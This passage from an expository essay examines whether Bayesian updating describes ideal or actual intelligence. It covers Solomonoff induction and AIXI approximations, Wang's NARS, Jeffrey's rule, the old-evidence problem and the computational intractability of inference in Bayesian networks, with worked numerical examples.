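Ngo's main objection in *Against strong bayesianism* would apply even if all these problems had solutions. He asks readers to imagine a version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical AI that consists entirely of a gigantic lookup table. This version stores the best action for every sequence of inputs it could receive in a million years. It would behave like an ideal superintelligence, but studying it would teach us little about intelligence, because it only looks things up.

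Such a table would also be enormous. If Blockhead received just one bit per second, the table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries to cover every possible first five minutes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian is misleading in the same way. To update on evidence, a Solomonoff reasoner has to simulate every possible universe up to the moment when the evidence appears. Ngo argues that this is a different type of operation from thinking and only looks the same in the infinite limit.

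Ngo illustrates the point with a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to take every far-fetched possibility seriously, including that an evil demon is deceiving her, and to stop testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, because an ideal Bayesian can just update afterwards. Bob, who recommended Bayesianism to her, keeps telling her to use common sense instead. Ngo concludes that people rely mostly on their intuitions when they apply the ideal. He accepts some Bayesian advice, such as starting from base rates, but thinks each piece should be judged on its own merits.

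A commenter on the essay replied that Solomonoff induction is like the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. If an engine takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300, no design can turn more than 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of the heat into work. Knowing this limit doesn't by itself improve an engine, and a Carnot engine would have to run infinitely slowly. But an engineer whose engine reaches 30% can use the limit to see how much improvement is possible, and that a hotter source would raise the limit. The commenter argued that a good AI designer should know about Solomonoff induction for the same reason, and that people can extract useful rules of thumb from it, such as Occam's razor.

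The comparison shows that an ideal can be useful even if nobody could build it. But anyone can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures, while Solomonoff's limit on mistakes depends on K, which is incomputable. Kersten and Mamassian could say that a person's efficiency was 5% because they could calculate what their ideal observer would do. Nobody can calculate how close a doctor comes to Solomonoff induction. For the same reason, Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure of intelligence into a practical test is not straightforward.

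The comparison with Blockhead is also imperfect, because someone else had to work out every answer in Blockhead's table, and the table doesn't explain why those answers are good. Solomonoff induction finds its own answers from the data, and the halving argument explains why they are good. That explanation gives the ideal claim some support, since another method might predict well for a related reason. Ngo's objection is stronger against the mechanism claim, because much of human thinking is deciding which few possibilities deserve attention, and a reasoner that runs every program never has to do this.

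### What approximations have achieved

The *Treatise* compares Solomonoff induction to perfect chess, which would require following every line of play to the end of the game. No computer can do that, but Deep Blue searched part of the way, estimated the rest, and beat the world champion in 1997. If the comparison holds, an approximation of Solomonoff induction should also work well.

One such version is *context tree weighting*, which researchers developed for compressing data. Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next symbol from the last few. For example, a tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.9 if the last symbol was 1, and otherwise look one symbol further back. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five symbols, and the number roughly squares with each further step. The method gives simpler trees more weight, as Solomonoff did, and can calculate the exact weighted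 average over all of them from a single tree that is quick to update. The tradeoff is a much smaller hypothesis space. For example, a method that uses only the last five emeralds can't represent the idea that the colour changes after the hundredth.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It extended context tree weighting to include actions and combined it with a planner that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. The agent achieved encouraging results in several environments it didn't know in advance, including some with chance events and hidden information.

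Kolmogorov complexity has practical approximations too. Two objects are similar if a short program can turn one into the other, and an ordinary file compressor can roughly estimate that program's length. Researchers used this idea to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA and to build a family tree of more than 50 languages. Still, the *Treatise*, which strongly favors Solomonoff's approach, described the approximations of his predictor in 2011 as either infeasible or fairly crude and limited.

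Computable versions of AIXI can also have the same problems as AIXI itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present an agent called AIQI that uses universal induction to predict how much reward will follow an action, without modelling the environment that produces it. They prove that its performance eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible. AIXI and the earlier universal agents all divided their belief among descriptions of the world, but this result shows that an agent can, in theory, succeed in a vast range of environments without doing so.

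*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. It examines four routes beyond human-level AI: scaling up, new paradigms, large groups of AI systems, and self-improving AI. It uses the theory to describe where progress could lead, much as an engineer uses Carnot's limit.

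Other researchers apply the theory to existing systems. As its title suggests, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) connects it to the models behind chatbots. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, objects that this leaves out training. Solomonoff's method predicts the continuation of one sequence, while a language model learns from many separate texts. Joining the texts end to end would add information that isn't in any of them, such as their arbitrary order.

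Young's alternative resembles the hierarchical model that learned about bags of marbles. It assigns a probability to each universal machine and updates these probabilities on the collection of texts, so it can learn which machine makes the texts simple. Its average excess error shrinks to zero as the collection grows. Young proves that every prior of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary Solomonoff prior on some machine. Learning the machine from data therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of starting weights for the machines.

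## The update rule: what conditionalization can and cannot learn

Solomonoff's reasoner learns only by dropping programs that made wrong predictions, much as John ruled out the two negative groups after his blood test. But people also learn from averages, hints, voices they half recognize, and corrections to what they already believed. Pei Wang, who has worked on an alternative to Bayesian systems since the 1980s, argues that conditionalization can't handle most of these.

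### Knowledge that can only be built in

Wang (1993), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of condition that the usual notation doesn't separate. The *implicit condition* is the background knowledge someone uses to choose a prior. The *explicit condition* is the evidence the reasoner then conditionalizes on. In John's case, the public-health figures and the test's error rates are implicit, and the positive result is explicit.

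An explicit condition has to meet three requirements:

- It is simply true or false. "The test was positive" qualifies, but "the test was probably positive" does not.
- It is already in the reasoner's space, so that it has a probability.
- Its prior probability is above zero.

Background knowledge doesn't have to meet any of them. Suppose that a week after John's test, the health department corrects its figures, and the disease turns out to affect 5% of people instead of 2.5%. If John had known this at the start, his prior would have been 0.05 and his posterior

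(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

But his space contains only four kinds of people, who are either ill or healthy and test either positive or negative. "The disease affects 5% of people" is not a statement about which kind he is, so he never gave it a probability and can't conditionalize on it. He can sensibly throw out his prior and redo the calculation, but that isn't conditionalization. Wang therefore concludes that some knowledge can be built into a Bayesian system but never learned by it.

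A reasoner with a small space can also run out of things to learn. Once John knows that he tested positive, neither "positive" nor "negative" can be news to him again. Wang calculates that a reasoner whose space contains N statements can learn fewer than N/2 of them. John's four groups give 16 statements, one for each subset of the groups, so he can learn fewer than eight. In fact he can learn at most three times, because each new fact must rule out at least one of the four groups. Solomonoff's space is infinite and has no such limit.

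A Bayesian can again reply that the hypothesis space was too small, and that John could have treated the correction as ordinary evidence if the space had included hypotheses about how common the disease is. But John has to add those hypotheses before the correction arrives, and the larger model still has background assumptions, such as the test's error rates.

Michaud (2025) raised the problem on a mailing list in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?*. Wang replied that a new possibility forces a Bayesian to redefine the whole distribution. He wrote that if a die turns out to have a seventh outcome, there is no easy way to modify the old probabilities locally. This is a little too strong, since reverse Bayesianism modifies them by shrinking the probabilities of the other six outcomes by the same factor, though it doesn't supply the probability of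 the seventh.

Wang accepts that the Bayesian approach works in domains where the background knowledge never needs to change, or where new knowledge always replaces the old completely. The light switch and the ridge experiment are close to the first case, so Wang's argument does not undermine the benchmark claim. It counts against the mechanism claim, because a mind that lives for decades must correct its background knowledge many times.

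### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called himself a Bayesian, had already given up the requirement that evidence be certain. His *Bayesianism with a Human Face* describes a listener who is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. As soon as she hears the voice she is fairly sure who it is, though she couldn't describe the features of the sound that convinced her. She has learned something, but she hasn't become certain of any sentence that she could conditionalize on. Jeffrey thought most everyday recognition was like this, including recognizing friends' faces, handwriting and familiar foods.

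*Jeffrey's rule* carries the change through to her other beliefs. Let A be a statement whose probability has changed to m, and let x be any other statement. Then

new P(x) = P(x | A) × m + P(x | not A) × (1 − m)

Suppose A is "the reader is Olivier" and x is "the reader loved Vivien Leigh", the actress Olivier married. The listener gives x a probability of 0.9 if the reader is Olivier and 0.2 if it is Gielgud. If the voice makes her 0.7 confident that it is Olivier, the new probability of x is

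0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

If m is 1, the second term disappears and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization.

The rule is correct only if the two conditional probabilities stay the same, a condition called *rigidity*. Rigidity seems to hold here, because the sound of a voice is no evidence about whether Olivier loved Leigh. If the reader broke off to dedicate a sonnet to Leigh, the 0.9 and the 0.2 would both rise, and the listener couldn't use the rule. Jeffrey claimed only that the rule is right when rigidity holds.

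### Replacement or revision?

The listener's probability for x ends at 0.69 however confident she was, before she heard the voice, that the reader was Olivier. If that confidence had been 0.1, her probability for x would have started at 0.27, and if it had been 0.95, at 0.865. Either way, the 0.7 replaces her earlier probability for A. Wang therefore calls Jeffrey's rule *updating*, meaning replacement, and keeps the word *revision* for combining old and new evidence. He thinks people seldom abandon an opinion completely when they hear a different one.

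Unlike ordinary conditionalization, replacement also makes the order of the evidence matter. If one piece of evidence moves the listener's probability to 0.7 and a second moves it to 0.4, she ends at 0.4, but in the opposite order she ends at 0.7.

Wang's criticism is fair if the 0.7 is a message from someone else. But Jeffrey takes it to be the listener's own opinion *after* hearing the voice, so it already reflects her prior beliefs. Jeffrey's rule still has a limitation, because it extends a change in her opinion of A to everything connected with A but doesn't determine how large that change should be. The most skilful part, getting from a sound to 0.7, happens before the rule applies. A defender of the ideal claim can say that her hearing made this step by Bayesian updating, with the exact pattern of sound as its evidence. That may be true, but it's a hypothesis about her auditory system,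 and the rule doesn't support it.

A Bayesian can also use someone else's uncertain report. Suppose a friend who identifies either actor correctly 70% of the time says that the reader is Olivier. The report is 7/3 times as probable if the reader is Olivier as if he is Gielgud, so the listener should multiply her odds on Olivier by 7/3. This raises a confidence of 0.1 to about 0.21, and a confidence of 0.95 to about 0.98. Wang counts this method as updating too, because it amounts to conditionalizing on an unstated proposition. That seems wrong, since her old opinion still affects her new one. But she does need to know how reliable her friend is and to have a space that includes what her friend might say.

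### Frequency and confidence

Wang thinks the underlying problem is that a single probability doesn't record the evidence behind it. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may give heads a probability of 0.5, and so may someone who has seen it land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. If the next three tosses land heads, the first person's probability should change much more than the second's. *The limitation of Bayesianism* (Wang, 2004) restates the argument and concludes that one probability per belief is not enough for a system that has to revise its beliefs.

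His alternative is the *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, or NARS, which stores two numbers with every statement. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines them as

frequency = positive evidence / all evidence

confidence = all evidence / (all evidence + k)

where k is a constant that the designer sets, such as 1 or 2. Economists and philosophers have long called the amount of evidence behind a belief its *weight*, and confidence is weight squeezed onto a scale from 0 to 1. A system that has seen one crow, which was black, gives "crows are black" a frequency of 1. So does a system that has seen 10,000 black crows. With k at 2, their confidences are 0.33 and 0.9998.

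Suppose a ferry company's records show that 90 of 100 crossings arrived on time, and a friend reports that only 1 of her 4 did. NARS adds up the evidence:

(90 + 1) / (100 + 4) = 91/104 = 0.875

Replacing the old frequency with the new one would have given 0.25, and averaging the two would have given 0.575. The confidence rises slightly, from 100/102 to 104/106. The order of the reports doesn't matter, and the system doesn't have to keep the original counts because it can calculate them from the frequency and confidence. If the friend's four crossings were already in the company's records, adding them would count them twice. When NARS detects that two beliefs share evidence, it uses only the one with the higher confidence.

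The same arithmetic lets NARS generalize. In an example from 1993, a user enters that about 90% of doves fly and that doves are birds, each with a confidence of 0.9. NARS derives that birds fly with a frequency of 0.9, but with a confidence of only 0.29, because doves are just one kind of bird. Similar information about swans leaves the frequency at 0.9 and raises the confidence to 0.45. When the user adds that penguins are birds and never fly, the frequency falls to 0.6 and the confidence rises to 0.55. NARS formed the statement "birds fly" when it had evidence for it, so nobody had to give the statement a prior beforehand. It can in principle do the same with any statement its language can express.

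The drawback is that each statement rests on its own body of evidence, so the system's beliefs as a whole need not fit any one probability distribution. Wang makes the betting rates for a statement and its negation add up to 1, to avoid a Dutch book on those two, but he doesn't require coherence across all statements at once, which he thinks a system with limited time and knowledge couldn't achieve.

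This looseness means NARS can give wrong answers to problems that Bayes' theorem solves correctly. To get from "ill people test positive" and "John tests positive" to "John is ill", NARS uses a rule for reasoning from effects to possible causes. With a frequency of 0.95 for the first statement, confidences of 0.9 for both, and k at 1, the conclusion has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of about 0.43, which corresponds to a betting rate of about 0.72. The rule doesn't account for how rare the disease is or how often healthy people test positive. A user could add the disease's rarity as another statement, but the combined result would depend on the confidences, and the rules would not ensure the Bayesian answer of 0.33. A user could also tell NARS that a third of those who test positive are ill, but then the user would already have done the Bayesian calculation.

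### A distribution over the frequency

Bayesians have a simple reply to the claim that probabilities can't record the weight of evidence. A reasoner can have a probability distribution over the ferry's long-run *frequency* of arriving on time, as well as a probability that the next crossing will be on time. If the prior spreads belief evenly over every frequency from 0 to 1, then after s successes in n trials the mean of the posterior is

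(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the company's records and the friend's crossings together, this is 92/106, or about 0.868. The difference from 0.875 comes from the even prior, which acts like one extra success and one extra failure. The posterior also depends on how much evidence there is. Before any crossings, the probability that the next one will be on time is 0.5, and three successes raise it to 0.8. After 50 successes in 100 crossings, three more successes raise it only from 0.5 to about 0.51.

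Wang argued in 1993 that a standard deviation can't measure confidence, because one success in one trial and ten in ten both have a spread of zero, though ten are better evidence. This is true of the spread of the results, but the standard deviation of the posterior shrinks from 0.24 after one success to 0.08 after ten.

Wang also objects that using a distribution over the frequency means assuming there is a true frequency to be found, which a system that is always open to new evidence can't assume. De Finetti's answer, as Jeffrey explains it, is that someone who doesn't believe in unknown objective chances can adopt the average of the probabilities those chances would give. For a coin she knows nothing about, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 on the second if the first was heads, while for a coin she knows to be fair, she gives 1/2 both times. The difference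 between ignorance and knowledge is in her *conditional* probabilities, so she doesn't need a second kind of number or a belief in true chances.

On this kind of problem the two approaches end up very close. When NARS has to bet, it combines frequency and confidence into an expectation:

(positive evidence + k/2) / (all evidence + k)

With k at 2, this is 92/106 for the ferry, exactly the Bayesian mean. Wang acknowledges the resemblance, and notes that Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, which gives an event a range of probabilities, produces the same range as NARS. He calls k a "personality parameter" and says it has no best value. A larger k makes the system more cautious, just as a prior concentrated near 0.5 would. NARS therefore still needs something like a prior, but reduces it to one number that is the same for every subject.

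*PLN and NARS* (2024) compares NARS with probabilistic logic networks, a reasoning system based on probability theory. It reports that the two often reach almost the same product of strength and confidence when the networks have very uncertain estimates of how common each category is. When those estimates are more certain, the networks' conclusions become strongly Bayesian and the two products no longer match.

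The reply therefore shows that a probability distribution can store the weight of evidence, but it doesn't help with evidence about something the reasoner never included in the model. Before using the formula, someone must decide that the ferry has a frequency of arriving on time, that all crossings are alike, and that belief should start out evenly spread. The company's records could have shaped those decisions beforehand, but conditionalizing on crossings can't undo them.

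The assumption that all crossings are alike is doubtful here. If the ferry were on time 90% of the time, a passenger would have only about a 1 in 270 chance of arriving on time at most once in four crossings. Perhaps the friend travels in winter, in which case neither 0.875 nor 0.868 is much use for planning a trip. A Bayesian whose hypothesis space included a seasonal difference would treat the conflicting records as evidence for it. Without that hypothesis, a Bayesian would just average the records. So would NARS, whose confidence always rises when it pools two bodies of evidence, even if they disagree.

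### Tests of Wang's system

Wang intends NARS to be much more than a repair to the update rule. *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (Wang, 1995) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) presents reasoning and learning as two aspects of one process in NARS. Wang's account is as ambitious as the mechanism claim, but the mechanism is different. The experimental evidence for it so far comes from small tasks.

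*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) tested five learning programs on balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. One was OpenNARS for Applications, a practical version of NARS, and the other four were standard reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards. Once a program could reliably keep the pole up, the experimenters swapped the controls, so that "left" pushed the cart right. After the program had retrained, they swapped the controls back.

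All five systems got much worse when the controls changed. When the controls returned to normal, only OpenNARS performed about as well as it had in the first phase, which suggests that it had kept what it learned there. Wang's theory predicts this sort of result, since NARS adds new evidence to old instead of overwriting it. But two of the reinforcement learners reached the target faster after each swap than before it. OpenNARS also received simplified input, because the designers had divided each of four measurements into four ranges, leaving 256 possible situations. They ran it only five times, because it behaved almost deterministically, and ran most of the others 30 times. None of the other systems was a Bayesian learner, so the experiment doesn't test Wang's argument against conditionalization.

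Johansson (2024) used the same program to study tasks from the psychology of animal learning, including one in which the rewarded response changes partway through. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) introduced a set of reasoning problems in English, each paired with a translation into the language of NARS. The set includes a problem only if OpenNARS gets the right answer from the translation, so it can test how well another program translates but not how often NARS reasons correctly.

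### Evidence that everyone already knew

Wang's remark that a fact can be news only once leads to a difficulty that the philosopher Clark Glymour had described in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980). Glymour points out that scientists often support new theories with old facts. Copernicus relied on observations that went back many centuries. In 1915, Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than fifty years, and other physicists found this extremely persuasive.

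By Bayesian standards it seemingly shouldn't have been. Let T be the theory and e the anomaly. If everyone is already certain of e, its probability is 1, and so is its probability given T. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(T | e) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

and the anomaly provides no support at all. In Wang's terms, the anomaly had become part of the implicit condition, where conditionalization can't reach it.

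One reply is that nobody is ever completely certain of an observation. But if physicists were already 99.9% sure of the anomaly, and the theory implied it, conditionalizing on it would raise the theory's probability only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

Another option is to use the probability that e would have had if nobody had known about it. This works for a coin, because there was a definite moment just before the toss. It is harder to apply to Mercury, because belief in the anomaly grew over decades and there is no obvious date to go back to. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger value around 1890. Both had used an approximation that might have produced the whole effect by mistake, and Eric Doolittle didn't confirm Newcomb's result by a different method until 1912. Glymour adds that if scientists ought to judge evidence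 this way, most of them are reasoning badly, because they haven't studied enough history to know what they would have believed.

The most promising reply is that physicists did learn something in 1915. They learned that general relativity *implies* the anomaly. The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed treating this logical fact as the evidence, and Jeffrey developed the idea with help from David Lewis and others. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.1. She thinks that it has a 0.9 chance of implying the right figure for Mercury if it is true, and a 0.05 chance if it is false. When she sees Einstein's calculation, her probability should rise to

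(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

Explaining a fact supports a theory only if the theory was more likely to explain that fact if true than if false. This condition rightly excludes some facts that a theory correctly explains. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value for an effect of gravity on light. That should make people trust the theory less, because a theory that implies something so remote from its subject probably contradicts itself, and a contradiction implies every statement.

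Glymour agrees that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what counts, but doubts that the connection is just implication. For example, general relativity combined with an irrelevant claim about eels also implies the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and nobody thinks the anomaly supports the claim about eels. He argues that if scientists recognize good evidence by the structure of the connection, their degrees of belief are at best a by-product. A Bayesian can answer that the structure determines the likelihoods and that the physicist still needs the calculation to know how far to change her mind.

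Garber's solution also requires a reasoner who is not logically omniscient, because an omniscient one would know what general relativity implies about Mercury as soon as she considered the theory. The physicist whose credence rises from 0.1 to 0.67 can learn from Einstein's calculation only because it takes time to work out a theory's consequences.

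## The cost of computing the answer

A set of probabilities also has consequences, and working them out can take far longer than Einstein's calculation did. John's blood test is easy because it involves only two propositions, that he is ill and that he tests positive. These can be true or false in four combinations, and he needs probabilities for only three of them because all four add up to 1. In general, n propositions have 2ⁿ combinations, and someone who wants to answer any question about them needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Davis's 30 statements need about a billion. Most adults have opinions about far more than 300 propositions, but even 300 would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

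Reading such a table is as laborious as storing it. To find the probability of one proposition, a reasoner has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is true, which make up half the table.

### How independence shrinks the table

A *Bayesian network* avoids the full table by recording only which propositions depend directly on which others. Suppose Rosa, whose car wouldn't start, considers five propositions:

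| Proposition | Depends directly on | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| The night was cold | nothing | 1 |
| The battery is flat | the cold | 2 |
| The tank is empty | nothing | 1 |
| The headlights are dim | the battery | 2 |
| The engine won't start | the battery and the tank | 4 |

The battery needs two numbers because Rosa needs one probability for cold nights and another for mild ones. The engine needs four because the battery and the tank have four combinations. The probability that all five propositions are true is then a product:

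P(cold) × P(flat | cold) × P(empty) × P(dim | flat) × P(won't start | flat and empty)

Ten numbers replace 31. If each of 300 propositions depends directly on at most three others, 300 × 2³ = 2,400 numbers are enough. But the saving disappears if propositions have many direct influences. Each added influence doubles the count, so a proposition with ten direct influences needs 1,024 numbers by itself. This doubling is why Bob needed about a million past applicants to predict who would get a job.

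Every connection that Rosa leaves out of her network is an assumption about the world. For instance, the network implies that once she knows whether the battery is flat, she can learn nothing more about the headlights from the weather. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows how such assumptions can go wrong, using the example of a patient who takes five tests for one disease. Suppose John takes four more tests with the same error rates as his first, and all five are positive. If their errors are independent, each result multiplies his odds of being ill by 19, and he ends with odds of about 63,000 to 1 that he is ill. If something unusual in his blood affects all five tests in the same way, the last four add no information and his probability stays at 0.33. To find the right answer between these extremes, he needs to know how the errors are correlated, and he may not have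 the data.

### Evidence ties things together

A network that is small enough to store may still be hard to use. Some large networks are easy. If each day's weather depends only on the day before, then

P(rain tomorrow) = P(rain | rain today) × P(rain today) + P(rain | dry today) × P(dry today)

Repeating this step 299 times gives the probability of rain on the 300th day, without anyone writing out the 2³⁰⁰ possible histories.

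Evidence about a shared effect makes the computation harder. Suppose the battery is flat with probability 0.03, the tank is empty with probability 0.02, and the car fails to start exactly when at least one of these is true. The probability of failure is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 0.0494. When the car fails, the probability of a flat battery rises to 0.03/0.0494, or 0.61, and that of an empty tank to 0.40. If Rosa then finds that the tank is empty, the probability of a flat battery falls back to 0.03, because the empty tank already explains the failure. The battery and the tank were independent before the car failed, but afterwards the probability of each depends on the state of the other, so Rosa has to consider them together. When hundreds of causes share hundreds of effects, a few observations can make nearly all the causes depend on one another.

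### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists have a standard way of showing that a problem of this kind has no fast general solution, as far as anyone knows. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it has only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every possible group. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare such problems to a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.

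P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove that a new problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it.

NP-hardness therefore makes a problem intractable only if P and NP are different. Most computer scientists believe they are, according to Basu and Sabin, but the question was still open in December 2026. NP-hardness also doesn't mean that the time needed to solve a problem must grow exponentially. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) mentions a new algorithm that refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*, a well-known conjecture that such growth is unavoidable. Fortnow expects this algorithm will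 never beat the programs people already use.

### A party as a Bayesian network

Suppose a host is choosing among three guests, Dora, Emil and Fay. At least one of Dora and Emil must come, Emil and Fay can't both come, and Dora will come only if Fay does. The host can turn this puzzle into a Bayesian network by tossing a fair coin to decide whether each guest comes. The network has a proposition for each condition and a final proposition that all the conditions hold. Two of the eight possible guest lists work (Emil alone, or Dora with Fay), so the final proposition has a probability of 0.25.

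With 300 guests and several hundred conditions, the network is still small enough to write down. The probability of the final proposition is the number of acceptable lists divided by 2³⁰⁰, so it is above zero only if an acceptable list exists. Deciding whether one exists is a version of the *satisfiability problem*, which is NP-hard. A method that always calculated exact probabilities in Bayesian networks quickly could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard.

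Exact inference may be even harder than this suggests, because it requires counting the acceptable lists, not just checking whether any exist. Nobody knows whether a computer can do this counting in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a recent proof by Anthropic that computing a closely related quantity, the permanent of a grid of numbers, takes more than polynomially many steps if each step is an addition or a multiplication. Computers can also perform other operations, so the original question remains open.

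Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the answer with a guaranteed limit on the error is also NP-hard, even though an approximate answer would be good enough for most purposes. Suppose a fast method always gave an answer between half and double the true probability. Its answer for the final proposition would be zero exactly when no acceptable list existed, so the method would also solve the puzzle quickly.

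The other kind of guarantee allows a fixed error, such as 0.1 in either direction. Suppose a fast method could give any conditional probability with an error of less than 0.5. The host asks for the probability that Dora is on the list, given that every condition holds. If the answer is at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so at least one acceptable list includes her and the host can invite her. If the answer is below 0.5, the true probability is below 1, so at least one acceptable list leaves her out. The host adds this decision to the evidence and asks about Emil. After 300 questions, the host has a complete list and can check it against the conditions. If the list fails, no acceptable list exists.

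Dagum and Luby showed that it is NP-hard to estimate probabilities in every Bayesian network with a guaranteed error even slightly below 0.5. This result is surprisingly strong, because answering 0.5 to every question never gives an error of more than 0.5.

A person may want only the best overall explanation, without a probability for each part. When Rosa's car fails, "flat battery, fuel in the tank" has a probability of about 0.595, "good battery, empty tank" has 0.393, and both faults together have 0.012. Picking the best of these three is easy, but 30 possible faults would give about a billion explanations. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, summarizes the proven results on this problem. Solomon Shimony showed in 1994 that finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi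 showed in 1998 that finding one almost as probable is NP-hard too. Even finding an explanation with a probability of at least some fixed value, such as 0.01, is NP-hard, by a result of Shimony's.

### Approximation works only on the right inputs

Bayesian psychologists often respond that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference. Kwisthout and colleagues agree that brains probably use many quick, inexact methods, but they object that approximation by itself doesn't make an intractable problem tractable, so a theorist has to do more than say that the brain approximates.

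They recognize that this will seem odd to modellers whose approximate programs run quickly and give good answers. Their explanation is that the theory covers more cases than the program handles well. The theory, at Marr's top level, says that people find the most probable explanation for *any* combination of beliefs and observations. The program works well only on some combinations. The modeller tests it on those, and then claims success for the whole theory.

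If the tug-of-war system used sampling on the party problem with three guests, a quarter of its runs would fit the conditions and be kept. If only one list in 2³⁰⁰ were acceptable, the system would almost certainly never produce a run that fit. Better sampling methods exist, but Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that approximation by sampling is also intractable in general.

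As a remedy, Kwisthout and colleagues propose stating which inputs the theory covers and then proving that the calculation is tractable for those inputs. The best-known restriction limits a network's *tree-width*, which roughly measures how far its connections are from forming a simple branching tree. One way to define it is to suppose that a reasoner removes the propositions one at a time. Before removing a proposition, the reasoner summarizes its influence in a table that covers all the propositions still connected to it, and then connects those propositions to one another. The tree-width is the number of propositions in the largest table, when the reasoner chooses the order of removal that makes that table as small as possible.

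The chain of rainy days has a tree-width of 1, because each table covers only one neighbouring day. Rosa's network has a tree-width of 2, because removing "the engine won't start" leaves a table for the battery and the tank together. For yes-or-no propositions, the work is roughly proportional to

number of propositions × 2^(tree-width)

With 300 propositions, that is 2,400 for a tree-width of 3 and about 4 × 10³² for a tree-width of 100. The tree-width can be large even when each proposition has few direct connections. For example, a picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, has a tree-width of 100.

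When the tree-width is small, the reasoner can calculate the *exact* answer quickly. Kwisthout adds a second condition, that each variable can take only a limited number of values.

### Jekyll, Hyde and the scalpel

Researchers have made similar claims for predictive coding and its hierarchy of brain areas. The philosopher Andy Clark described it as a tractable version of the hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, reply that this depends on what sort of causal models the brain uses, which the theory doesn't specify. They compare heuristics, such as repeatedly making whichever small change most improves an explanation, with methods that really do approximate the Bayesian answer:

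| The brain's causal models | Heuristics | Bayesian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Bayesian and tractable | Bayesian and tractable |
| Intermediate | Tractable, perhaps Bayesian | Bayesian, perhaps tractable |
| Unrestricted | Tractable but not Bayesian | Bayesian but not tractable |

Heuristics can fail on complicated models because a method that makes only small improvements will stop at an explanation that is better than all similar ones, even if a quite different one is much better.

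Simple models may be enough for much of vision, but probably not for understanding people. In an example from the predictive coding literature, an observer sees a man pick up a scalpel. The man means to heal if he is Dr Jekyll and to hurt if he is Mr Hyde. The example treats this as a simple link from identity to intention, but Blokpoel and colleagues point out that an observer might judge which man it is from the place, the patient's health, the weather and the man's mood, all of which can affect one another. Adding levels to the predictive coding hierarchy doesn't generally help, because a complicated model can't always be split into simple ones.

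They leave open the possibility that the brain is Bayesian. The world's regularities don't seem to be arbitrarily complicated, so evolution may have given the brain models rich enough to be useful and restricted enough to be tractable. But nobody had identified the restriction, and without it the claim that the brain works by Bayesian updating doesn't explain how the brain could do the computation.

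### Choosing well without calculating the probabilities

A mind could avoid some of this work if it needed only to choose good actions. Suppose John has to decide whether to have treatment, and values the outcomes as follows:

| | Treatment | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy | 4 | 8 |

Treatment is better than waiting if his probability of being ill is above one third and worse if it is below, so he doesn't need to know whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

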